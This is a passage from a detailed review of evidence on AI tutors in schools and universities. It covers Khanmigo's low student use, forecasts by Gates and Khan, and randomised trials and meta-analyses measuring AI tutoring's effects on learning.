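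That growth is in access. *Learning in the Open*, a Khan Academy post from the spring of 2026, reports 108 million interactions since launch and an average of 269,000 each weekday. Khan Academy also acknowledges in the post that only around 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo. If 700,000 students have access, that is about 105,000 students. The percentage matches the top of the range Gates gave for the "most motivated", but this may be a coincidence because Khan Academy doesn't define engagement.

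One of the first schools to use Khanmigo was Hobart High School in Indiana, which appeared with Khan on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Matt Barnum, who wrote the Chalkbeat article, found mixed views there. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher, liked Khanmigo's encouraging tone, but her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and still wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class. A few of her most advanced students use AI to learn new topics, but more of her students use it to find answers. The district's superintendent, Peggy Buffington, was more positive, saying that students had become much better at asking Khanmigo questions and could now get homework help at home.

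In the article, published in April 2026, Khan told Barnum that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event" and that "They just didn't use it much". He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said, "So far, I am not seeing the revolution in education." She had hoped that AI would adapt lessons to each student's needs and interests, but she said this hadn't happened, partly because the AI can respond only to what students ask, and students are not good at asking questions.

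Critics took this as a confession. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, declared dead the idea that software could tutor as well as a person. Audrey Watters had also criticised the press coverage of MOOCs in 2012. Her Second Breakfast piece, *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, contrasted Khan's admission with his TED talk.

Khan replied that he had never said AI tutoring had failed, only that its first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped. He wrote that Khanmigo had behaved like a human tutor for the students who engaged with it, and that the models had become far better at mathematics but were still poor at producing new teaching material to match school standards. He also pointed to better state mathematics results among Newark students who used Khan Academy. Those results do not show whether AI tutoring helped, because Khan Academy's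 exercises and videos may have produced the gains without Khanmigo.

Both sides overstate what low use can show. It is strong evidence against the prediction that students would eagerly use an AI tutor once they had one, but much weaker evidence about how much they would learn if something led them to use it. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low also found little serious use of Khanmigo. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat in August 2026 that a keen student could already use it as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

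Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo because, a spokesperson told Barnum, students were not seeking its help as much as the organisation had hoped. The old version appeared beside an exercise and responded only when a student asked for help. The new one offers help while a student is working and asks her to explain how she reached an answer, though she can still ignore it. The support it gives depends on whether she has tried the problem yet and whether the skill is new or under review. It also has information about which skills she has mastered, so it can suggest reviewing a prerequisite. After trying the changes in selected districts, Khan Academy planned to extend them to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026.

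Khan Academy's redesign is based on a new prediction that students will accept help they would not have asked for. Khan Academy is checking whether students who received help can solve the next problem on their own, and it reports promising early findings but gives no figures. This is a better measure than the number of conversations, but not as good as a later test.

### Which predictions have come due

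The table lists the main predictions and their status at the end of 2026. Where a prediction has no stated measure of success, the table includes a suggested one if the wording allows it.

| Prediction | Made | Due | What would count as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will give feedback on writing (Gates) | 2023 | 2024 | Working tools | True |
| AI will get much better at mathematics (Gates) | 2023 | 2024 | Far fewer errors | True |
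| AI will bring a meaningful benefit in education (Gates) | 2023 | About 2028 | Gains on broad tests | Not yet due |
| AI could transform education (Gates) | 2023 | 2028–2033 | Unclear | Not yet due, and vague |
| Great tutoring will be free and commonplace (Gates) | 2025 | 2035 | Wide use, with gains like those from human tutors | Not yet due |
| AI will tutor as well as any human (Gates) | 2023 | No date | At least 0.3 SD | Open |
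| Every student will have an amazing personal tutor (Khan) | 2023 | No date | Access and serious use by nearly all students | Not met; Khan has lowered his expectations |
| Students won't engage with AI tutors (Warner) | 2024 | No date | Low use in ordinary schools | True of the first Khanmigo; open for the new one |
| AI may widen gaps (Woolley-Wilson) | 2023 | No date | A larger outcome gap with AI than without | Open |
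| AI could lead many people to learn less (Gates) | 2026 | No date | Unclear | Too vague |

Of the forecasts whose dates have passed, only ones about software have proved correct. The forecasters deserve some credit, since many people in 2023 doubted that language models would ever be good at mathematics. But these results are little help in judging the forecasts about students, which depend on whether students choose to work with the software. The parts of the MOOC founders' predictions that fell short also depended on students.

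Khan's change of mind also makes his position harder to test. He told Barnum he now sees AI as "part of the solution" and that the biggest lever is "investing in the human systems". That is more believable than what he said in 2023, but almost any gain from Khanmigo would be consistent with it.

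## Experiments in which students were set to work with an AI tutor

Many students never gave Khanmigo a serious try, so its first years are poor evidence of how much an AI tutor can teach. Researchers can measure that separately by giving students a fixed period with a tutor and then testing them without it. Nearly everyone assigned to the tutor uses it, so the effect of being assigned to it is close to the effect of using it. But such an experiment cannot show whether students would use the tutor if they were free to do something else.

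In a November review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) count 52 papers on AI in education with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. The papers' results vary widely, partly because researchers have compared AI tutors with alternatives ranging from expert human tutors to no teaching at all.

### Compared with a good class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor. The other group covered it in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of only listening. The groups swapped the following week for a lesson on fluid flow. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

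The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. After controlling for earlier physics results, the AI lesson's advantage was 0.63 standard deviations. Kestin and colleagues think the real advantage was larger, because some students scored so close to full marks that the test couldn't measure everything they had learned. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class. The first version of the paper said that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor, but the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says "significantly more".

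An effect of 0.63 SD is three times the threshold for a large one, but it comes from a test closely matched to a single lesson and taken right after it, and such tests tend to show larger effects. All 194 students were due to have one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class, but the analysis includes only 142 tests taken after the AI lesson, compared with 174 taken after the class. If students who got stuck at home were less likely to take the test, the average score after the AI lesson is too high. Adjusting for earlier physics results would correct only part of this bias.

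The experiment also tested more than conversation with an AI, because the AI lessons included videos and led students through each problem in a fixed order. The researchers gave the tutor step-by-step solutions so that it would not have to work them out. Students could go at their own pace, as they can in a MOOC. The result is good evidence that a carefully built online lesson with an AI tutor can beat a good class for well-prepared students, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tutor's replies.

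### Compared with human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Students who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a written hint or a text chat with a tutor. The tutor, chosen at random, was either a person or LearnLM, Google's model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

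When students then retried the same question, 65% got it right after a hint, 91% after a chat with a person and 93% after a chat with LearnLM. This is weak evidence of learning, since a student who ruled out her first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. A better measure is the first question of the next unit, which was on a new topic and which students answered without help. On that question, 56% of students were right after hints, 61% after human tutoring and 66% after LearnLM. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors may be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Its lead of 10 points over hints is much more certain.

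The supervising tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later check of the edited ones found only five factual errors. The tutors most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept questioning students who were losing patience. One tutor described a typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Without a supervisor, some of these students might have quit, so the trial is evidence for AI and a person working together.

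In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors without supervisors. Their company, Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to study for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Participants took a test of 27 mathematical or verbal questions, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. They then took a second test with new questions.

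Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is one and a half to two extra correct answers. The difference is about 0.38 SD, but this is measured against the spread of students' gains, whereas most trials use the spread of their scores. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from being tutored, since an hour alone with a book of practice questions would probably have helped too.

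The difference between AI and human tutors was only 0.58 points, in favour of the humans. As in the Russian trial of online courses, finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that the two are equally good. Northcutt and colleagues therefore used an *equivalence test*, which works in three steps:

1. Choose a margin within which a difference counts as too small to matter. They chose 0.25 SD of students' gains, or 4.09 percentage points in either direction.
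2. Calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference. Here, the AI tutors could plausibly be anywhere from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better.
3. Declare the two equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin, as it does here.

The margin for equivalence is generous: human tutoring beat the videos by about 6.7 points, and an AI tutor could lose 60% of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The range actually found is narrower but still allows a loss of about a third. AI and human tutors were equivalent on the mathematical questions alone, but the researchers could not establish equivalence on the verbal ones.

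The range is also less certain than the number of participants suggests. Sessions taught by the same tutor are not independent, and adjusting for this left only 1.59 degrees of freedom, which is about as much information on how results vary as two or three independent observations would give. The figure is probably so low because a few people taught most of the human sessions.

If AI tutors are about as good as human ones for this purpose, their main advantage is price. An AI tutoring session cost between 7 cents and $21 on average, depending on the model, while Northcutt and colleagues put the market rate for a human tutor at $75 an hour. They had invited about 70,000 students to take part, and they excluded sessions in which participants made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other browser tabs. These exclusions make sense in a study of how well AI can teach, but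 they remove the students who matter most for predicting what would happen if a school gave everyone a tutor.

### Compared with no extra lessons

One of the most cited results comes from Ghana. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 1,000 students at 11 schools. All of them had their usual mathematics lessons, and one group also spent two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a tutor that runs on WhatsApp. After eight months, this group had improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the other. Much of Rori's teaching consists of short lessons and hints that people wrote in advance, so it is partly computer-assisted learning.

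In Nigeria, the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot based on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) found a gain of 0.23 SD in English and 0.31 SD on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. They equate the overall benefit to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. This conversion depends on how little students normally learn in a year, so a moderate gain can equal a long time at school.

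In both countries, the students with AI got extra hours of teaching and the others did not. The results can help a government choose between such a programme and none, but they don't separate the effect of the AI from that of the added time. A Google trial in Sierra Leone that Walker and colleagues include avoids this problem because students used the tutor during ordinary mathematics lessons. The gain was still 0.26 SD.

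### When a chatbot does the practice

The best evidence that AI can harm learning is the experiment in which students with ordinary ChatGPT did better in practice but worse on the test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran it in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the three parts of a session:

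1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students practised alone. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had a laptop with one of two AI tools.
3. Students put everything away and took an exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The school had placed students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, so the groups were similar at the start.

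Both tools used GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. It had instructions to tutor the student but also to do as the student asked, so it would usually solve a problem on request. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. It also had the correct answer and a list of common mistakes from the school's teachers. In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would typically get an equation, while GPT Tutor had instructions to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

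The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the researchers' estimates. The last column gives the difference in exam scores from the group without AI.

| Group | Practice | Exam | Effect on exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −0.19 SD |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.01 SD |

The 17% fall that newspapers quoted is the drop from 32.1 to 26.7 with GPT Base. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to −0.35 SD, so the harm could be slight or substantial. The estimate for GPT Tutor is precise enough to make even a gain of 0.1 SD unlikely.

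GPT Base seems to have done harm because students copied its answers without learning from them. Another possible cause was that it taught them wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?" In that case, exam scores should have fallen most on the problems where GPT Base tended to reason badly. Bastani and colleagues found that its bad reasoning lowered practice scores on those problems, but they found no sign that it lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although students who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

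Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, even though they had, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Students' opinions of an AI tutor are therefore poor evidence that it works.

Students took the exam straight after practising, so the experiment cannot show whether the harm lasted. It also cannot show which safeguard mattered most, because GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solution. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to copy, though homework often counts in ordinary schools too. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, which would help students who read the explanations, but students who copied answers would still miss the practice.

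Later experiments suggest that the harm depends on what students do with the chatbot. Walker and colleagues describe two experiments in which American college students used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material and then did better on tests taken without AI than students who had used other resources. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, the gain was still there a week later. Students who had mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly asked for drafts of their essay. However, students chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

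Giving students the answer immediately can work better than withholding it. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Students in this experiment had to attempt the task before they saw the answer, whereas those in Turkey could ask for it without trying.

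Rismanchian and colleagues, whose study is also in the Stanford review, found signs of the same harm outside experiments. In records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, they compared problems that students can easily paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste. After the release of ChatGPT, older students working unsupervised began to spend less time on the easily pasted problems. On supervised tests, their odds of solving those problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems, which is equivalent to a success rate falling from 80% to 75%. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because something else may have changed for only one type of problem, but it comes from 3.2 million records of ordinary use.

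### AI that advises a human tutor

AI can also help human tutors. Tutor CoPilot reads an online tutoring session as it happens and suggests what the tutor could say next, such as a question that might expose a student's mistake. The tutor decides whether to use the suggestion. In a two-month experiment with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools in low-income areas, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Tutor CoPilot to a randomly chosen group of the tutors. They report that those tutors' students were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. Students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained the most.

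This approach avoids one of the main difficulties with AI tutors, because the student doesn't have to seek help from a machine. A person starts the conversation and keeps it going. The approach costs more than an AI tutor alone because that person must be paid. Mastering a lesson's topic is also an easier test than a broad exam some months later.

Giving AI to teachers does not always help their students. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary teachers in Turkey a chatbot for tasks such as planning lessons and setting tests. Over a semester, it had no overall effect on exam scores, but it lowered students' motivation, and scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Walker and colleagues compare this to students who let AI do their work. Tutor CoPilot gave weaker tutors specific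 advice when they needed it, whereas the Turkish teachers had to judge the quality of the chatbot's material themselves.

### How the results fit together

The next table sets the main results side by side. A plus sign means that students with AI did better.

| Experiment | Comparison | Time with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | No extra lessons | 1 hour a week for 8 months | +0.37 SD |
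| World Bank, Nigeria | No extra lessons | 6 weeks | +0.23 SD in English |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | 1 hour | +6.2 points |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Human tutors | 1 hour | −0.6 points |
| Google and Eedi | Written hints | Short chats | +10 points |
| Google and Eedi | Human tutors | Short chats | +5.5 points, possibly zero |
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | About 50 minutes | +0.63 SD |
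| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Notes and textbook | 4 practice periods | −0.01 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Notes and textbook | 4 practice periods | −0.19 SD |

AI tutors reliably do better than no teaching and, in two experiments, came close to human tutors over short periods. Their results are much less consistent when compared with other ways of studying. At Harvard the AI lesson was far better than a good class, while in Turkey the best AI tool did no better than a textbook. These last comparisons are usually the relevant ones for a school, because its students already have lessons and books.

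Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises a favourable selection of four randomised trials and reports substantial learning gains in all of them. Walker and colleagues searched more widely and found that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Several experiments in their review found no immediate benefit over ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed working with AI more even when they learned no more from it.

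The review is a better guide than any single trial, but most of the research is recent and small. Of 868 papers added to Stanford's collection between October 2025 and June 2026, only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Twenty-eight of these studied tools for students, mostly in universities or with other adults, and only five were in American schools. Seventeen of the 28 had fewer than 200 participants. An experiment with 100 students in each of two groups would miss a true effect of 0.2 SD about 70% of the time, so many findings of "no difference" are weak evidence against a useful gain. The significant results from such small experiments are likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that early results from MOOC experiments were.

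Walker and colleagues also found no good evidence on whether gains from AI last. A few experiments retested students within about a week. One of the longest gaps was 45 days, in Barcaui's (2025) study of 85 Brazilian business students asked to prepare a presentation. Students who used ChatGPT took 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for those who worked without it, but they scored lower on a surprise test of their understanding.

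### The inflated averages

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which should solve the problem of small samples. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 existing meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. But Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious errors in every one. Education Week covered the problem in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026).

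Many of the underlying studies were not fair tests of AI. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured whether chatting with a bot made students feel less anxious, rather than whether it helped them learn. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. A journal retracted one of the meta-analyses almost a year after publishing it. By then it had been cited hundreds of times, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an NEPC post by the education researcher Ben Williamson.

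Publication bias, the tendency to publish mainly studies that find a benefit, raises the averages further. O'Neill found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically asked for research on its benefits. Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, estimated the effect of publication bias using 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. Correcting for it reduced the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.32.

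That average gives little support to the claim that AI tutors greatly increase learning, even though it is almost exactly at the threshold for a large effect. It combines many kinds of AI, including software from before ChatGPT, and correcting for publication bias does not fix unfair comparisons within the studies. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, so the average barely helps predict a particular tool's effect. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told Barshay that researchers should first specify how students use the AI. A school considering a tutor would learn more from one good trial of a similar tool, with similar students and a fair comparison, than from the average of all 1,840 effects.

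## Trials in which AI tutors were offered in ordinary schools and courses

Since 2024, several research teams have added AI tutors to ordinary lessons and courses, left students largely free to choose whether to use them, and compared whole groups, whether or not each student had used the tutor. Their results are closer to what a school could expect than those of experiments in which everyone used the tutor. Most of the teams also recorded how much students used the tutor, and these records matter as much as the test scores.

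### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

Oreopoulos and Low ran what is probably the largest and longest of these trials in public schools, in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Middle-school students there who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in these sessions, while the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. Because both groups attended the same schools, a good principal or a bad timetable affected them equally.

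In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison grades, which had their usual lessons, used other practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, for at least some of their sessions. The trial therefore measures what Khan Academy with Khanmigo adds to the teaching and software a district already has.

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but schools often shortened or cancelled sessions for tests, assemblies and trips. In the second year, students still in the remedial programme averaged 45 minutes a week.

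Across both years, assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.062 SD a year. The gain was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practised for nearly twice as many hours, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for the second year is from almost zero to 0.16 SD, so even the top of the range is below Kraft's threshold of 0.20 SD for a large effect. The trial is good evidence that offering this version of Khanmigo did not greatly increase learning.

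These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. By the last term, about 40% had done so. If Khan Academy helped students reach the score they needed to leave, excluding those who left would have removed more of the fastest improvers from the grades that used it than from the comparison grades, and so understated its effect.

There are two reasons for some caution about the second-year gain. In that year, students new to the programme gained 0.219 SD, compared with 0.093 SD for those in their second year with it. Perhaps the novelty wore off, but these groups were small and not fully comparable, and Oreopoulos and Low treat the result as exploratory. The test, called MAP, also determined which exercises Khan Academy set for each student, so the practice may have matched the test unusually well. The researchers had registered Tennessee's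 state test as a second main outcome, but its results were not ready when they published in August 2026.

### Whether the AI caused the gain

The trial had no third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the effect of Khanmigo cannot be separated from that of the exercises that came with it. Oreopoulos and Low instead calculated how much students gained per hour of practice and compared this with earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

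In the second year, the students assigned to the programme practised for an average of 10.8 hours and gained 0.084 SD, or about 0.0077 SD per hour. Using the same MAP test, Eames and colleagues (2026) found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour with ordinary Khan Academy practice, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice most efficiently into mastered skills. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice without AI would produce between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, so practice alone could account for the programme's entire gain.

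Khanmigo may still have helped. The plausible gain per hour in Tennessee ranges from almost zero to about 0.015 SD, so Khanmigo could have doubled the average gain from practice without the trial detecting it. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gained less per hour, yet the Tennessee students, all of whom had been behind, did nearly as well as the efficient classrooms. Oreopoulos and Low think this is because the students had regular supervised sessions with exercises at the right level. Help from Khanmigo could also explain it.

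Within the Khan Academy group, students who mastered one more skill per week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. This is weak evidence against Khanmigo, because a useful tutor would help by getting students to master more skills, and adjusting for those skills would hide its contribution.

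The usage records are a better reason to think that Khanmigo contributed little. They cover 563 second-year students, 96% of whom tried it. But the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. The next table shows the kinds of messages students sent.

| Kind of message | Share | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
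| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "just give me it" |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Students who did write after a mistake typically sent three messages in that session, and some sent many more. Getting students to start a conversation was harder than keeping one going, and more practice didn't help. Between the autumn and spring of the second year, students still in the programme went from 42 to 48 minutes of practice a week, but the number of chats stayed at about 2.6.

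An accidental test suggests that making Khanmigo more visible isn't enough either. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the software so that the chat window opened by itself soon after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. This is discouraging for Khan Academy's bet that students will accept help they haven't asked for. However, its later redesign does more than open a window, and the trial ended before schools received it.

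Oreopoulos and Low also describe a one-class experiment in the same district with a different AI tutor, which some students had to use after a mistake. The tutor's help made students more accurate on the next question. The estimated effect on a short test a week later was positive but small, and too imprecise to rely on.

The programme may still be worth buying. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year and raised scores by 0.062 SD a year, or roughly $24 for each 0.1 SD. A human tutoring programme that cost $3,000 per student and raised scores by 0.3 SD would cost $1,000 for each 0.1 SD. This comparison favours the software because it leaves out the cost of the staff who ran the sessions, whom the schools were already paying. A district that already employs such staff would get a modest gain for little extra money, but would have little reason to attribute that gain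 to the AI.

### How Sal Khan read the result

Khan Academy did not help design or run the trial. Its founder, Khan, welcomed the findings in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He chose 0.14 SD as the number to "anchor on" and argued that the averages of 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the benefit. He stressed that most of the comparison students used other educational software, so the gain is an improvement on existing tools rather than on no software. He is right about that, and it makes a small effect more impressive.

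His account of the 0.14 SD is less accurate. He describes it as the gain of students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low scaled up the average effect to allow for students who had left the sessions, rather than directly comparing those who stayed. If some of the students who left had learned things in the autumn that still helped them in the spring, 0.14 SD is too high. Khan suggests that it might be too low, because the students who left were improving fastest.

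The 0.14 SD in Khan's post is an estimate for the whole programme, including the exercises, and not for AI tutoring alone. Khan says plainly that students seldom used the AI tutor. He blames the difficulty of asking for help and an interface that waited for students to act, not any limitation of the tutor. The trial is consistent with that explanation, but also with the possibility that students tried the tutor and found it unhelpful.

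### A reading tutor that children used for minutes a week

In Tennessee, compulsory sessions at least got students to practise, but *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that setting time aside does not always do so. The study examined the use of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. In District A, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 had sessions after school. In District B, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 had them during the school day. The plan was for at least two half-hour sessions a week.

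Children who worked on the platform alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in District A and 5.2 in District B, while the company behind the platform says benefits typically begin at 30. Around four in ten children in District A and nearly half in District B never used it. In the weeks when children did use it, they spent 13 minutes on it in District A and 26 in District B, but on average they used it in only four or five weeks of a 14- to 31-week programme. The low averages come mainly from weeks with no use. Use varied a lot between schools, so adults may have been partly responsible for the low use. In the school with the most use, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week.

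The researchers tested whether a helper could get children to use the tutor more. They randomly assigned some children to small groups with a helper, either an after-school staff member (District A) or a middle-school student (District B). The helpers didn't teach reading. They talked with the children for about ten minutes, kept them working on the platform for 15 minutes, and ended with a short discussion. Although the talking left less time for the platform, children with a helper used it more, by one minute a week in District A and 4.4 minutes in District B.

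Over the whole programme, that added up to 22 extra minutes in District A and 98 in District B. Reading scores did not improve. This is not evidence against the AI tutor, because children in both groups had access to it and neither group used it much. Robinson made the same point in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), adding that "having access to this AI tutor isn't the same as using it".

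The same problem appears when states pay for or evaluate such software. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud. Among young children at risk of falling behind in reading, those who used Amira did better than similar children who did not. But only 249 of 8,036 at-risk children (3%) used it for the recommended time, and these may have been unusually motivated. Amira's chief executive told Jacobson that many independent teams had found consistent benefits. Susanna Loeb, one of Robinson's co-authors, said there was still no solid research showing that AI tutoring could work in the United States at scale.

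### Better results from Medly and Goblins

A trial in England found a much larger gain. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI tutor for the science GCSEs, exams that students in England take at about 16. They argue that ordinary trials take so long that the software has changed by the time the results appear. This happened in Tennessee, where Khan Academy had replaced the old Khanmigo before most people read about the trial. Their own trial lasted four weeks.

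The researchers randomly assigned individual students in Years 9 and 10 to one of two kinds of revision on a topic they had already studied, such as electrolysis. One group did a half-hour activity on Medly each week, with questions, feedback and marking based on the exam boards' criteria. The other had half an hour a week to revise the same topic with anything except Medly, and some of these students used other revision websites. On a test marked out of 35, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the comparison group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (plausible range 0.18 to 0.48).

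This comparison is more useful to a school than one with no extra work, but the result has several weaknesses. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 31% did not take the second, and the comparison group lost more students than the Medly group. An AI marked the answers and the students' own teachers checked the marks, with no independent marker who didn't know which group each student was in. The researchers could count the questions students answered on Medly but had no similar record for the comparison group's half-hours. Part of the gain may therefore come from students working harder when the software set the task. Medly also paid for the evaluation.

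If students did all four activities, they spent two hours on Medly and gained about 0.17 SD per hour, more than 20 times the Tennessee figure. This doesn't show that Medly teaches 20 times as fast, because its students spent their two hours on one topic and were then tested on that topic, whereas the MAP test covers all of middle-school mathematics. It is unknown whether students would make a similar gain on a real GCSE exam.

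Use of Goblins, a mathematics tutor for middle schools, was unusually high. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could get help by typing, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or talking to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half the students solved at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

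The researchers did not assign Goblins at random, so this difference may just reflect the motivation of students who do more mathematics. The usage figure is more informative. Jing Liu, who led the research, thinks students liked talking to the avatar. Barshay suggests that having teachers set the work also helped, which is plausible because students then have a reason to open the software even if they don't want help. But two problems a week is not much. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is close to the usual "5 percent problem".

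### Maryland: lower grades from a tool that few students used

Liu also led the second study in Barshay's article, a randomised trial at the University of Maryland that seemed to show serious harm. The university had developed an AI assistant, and its provost wanted it tested before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which took place in the autumn of 2025. The researchers put 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, and randomly gave half of the instructors the assistant to use in their classes. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using course materials that the instructor had selected.

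*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports on classes with 2,379 students. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with the AI assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract gives only the 0.37 SD figure. Students' recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD.

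Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that these effects are hard to believe, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use. Bartanen thinks this low use is the study's most important finding, although the abstract leaves it out.

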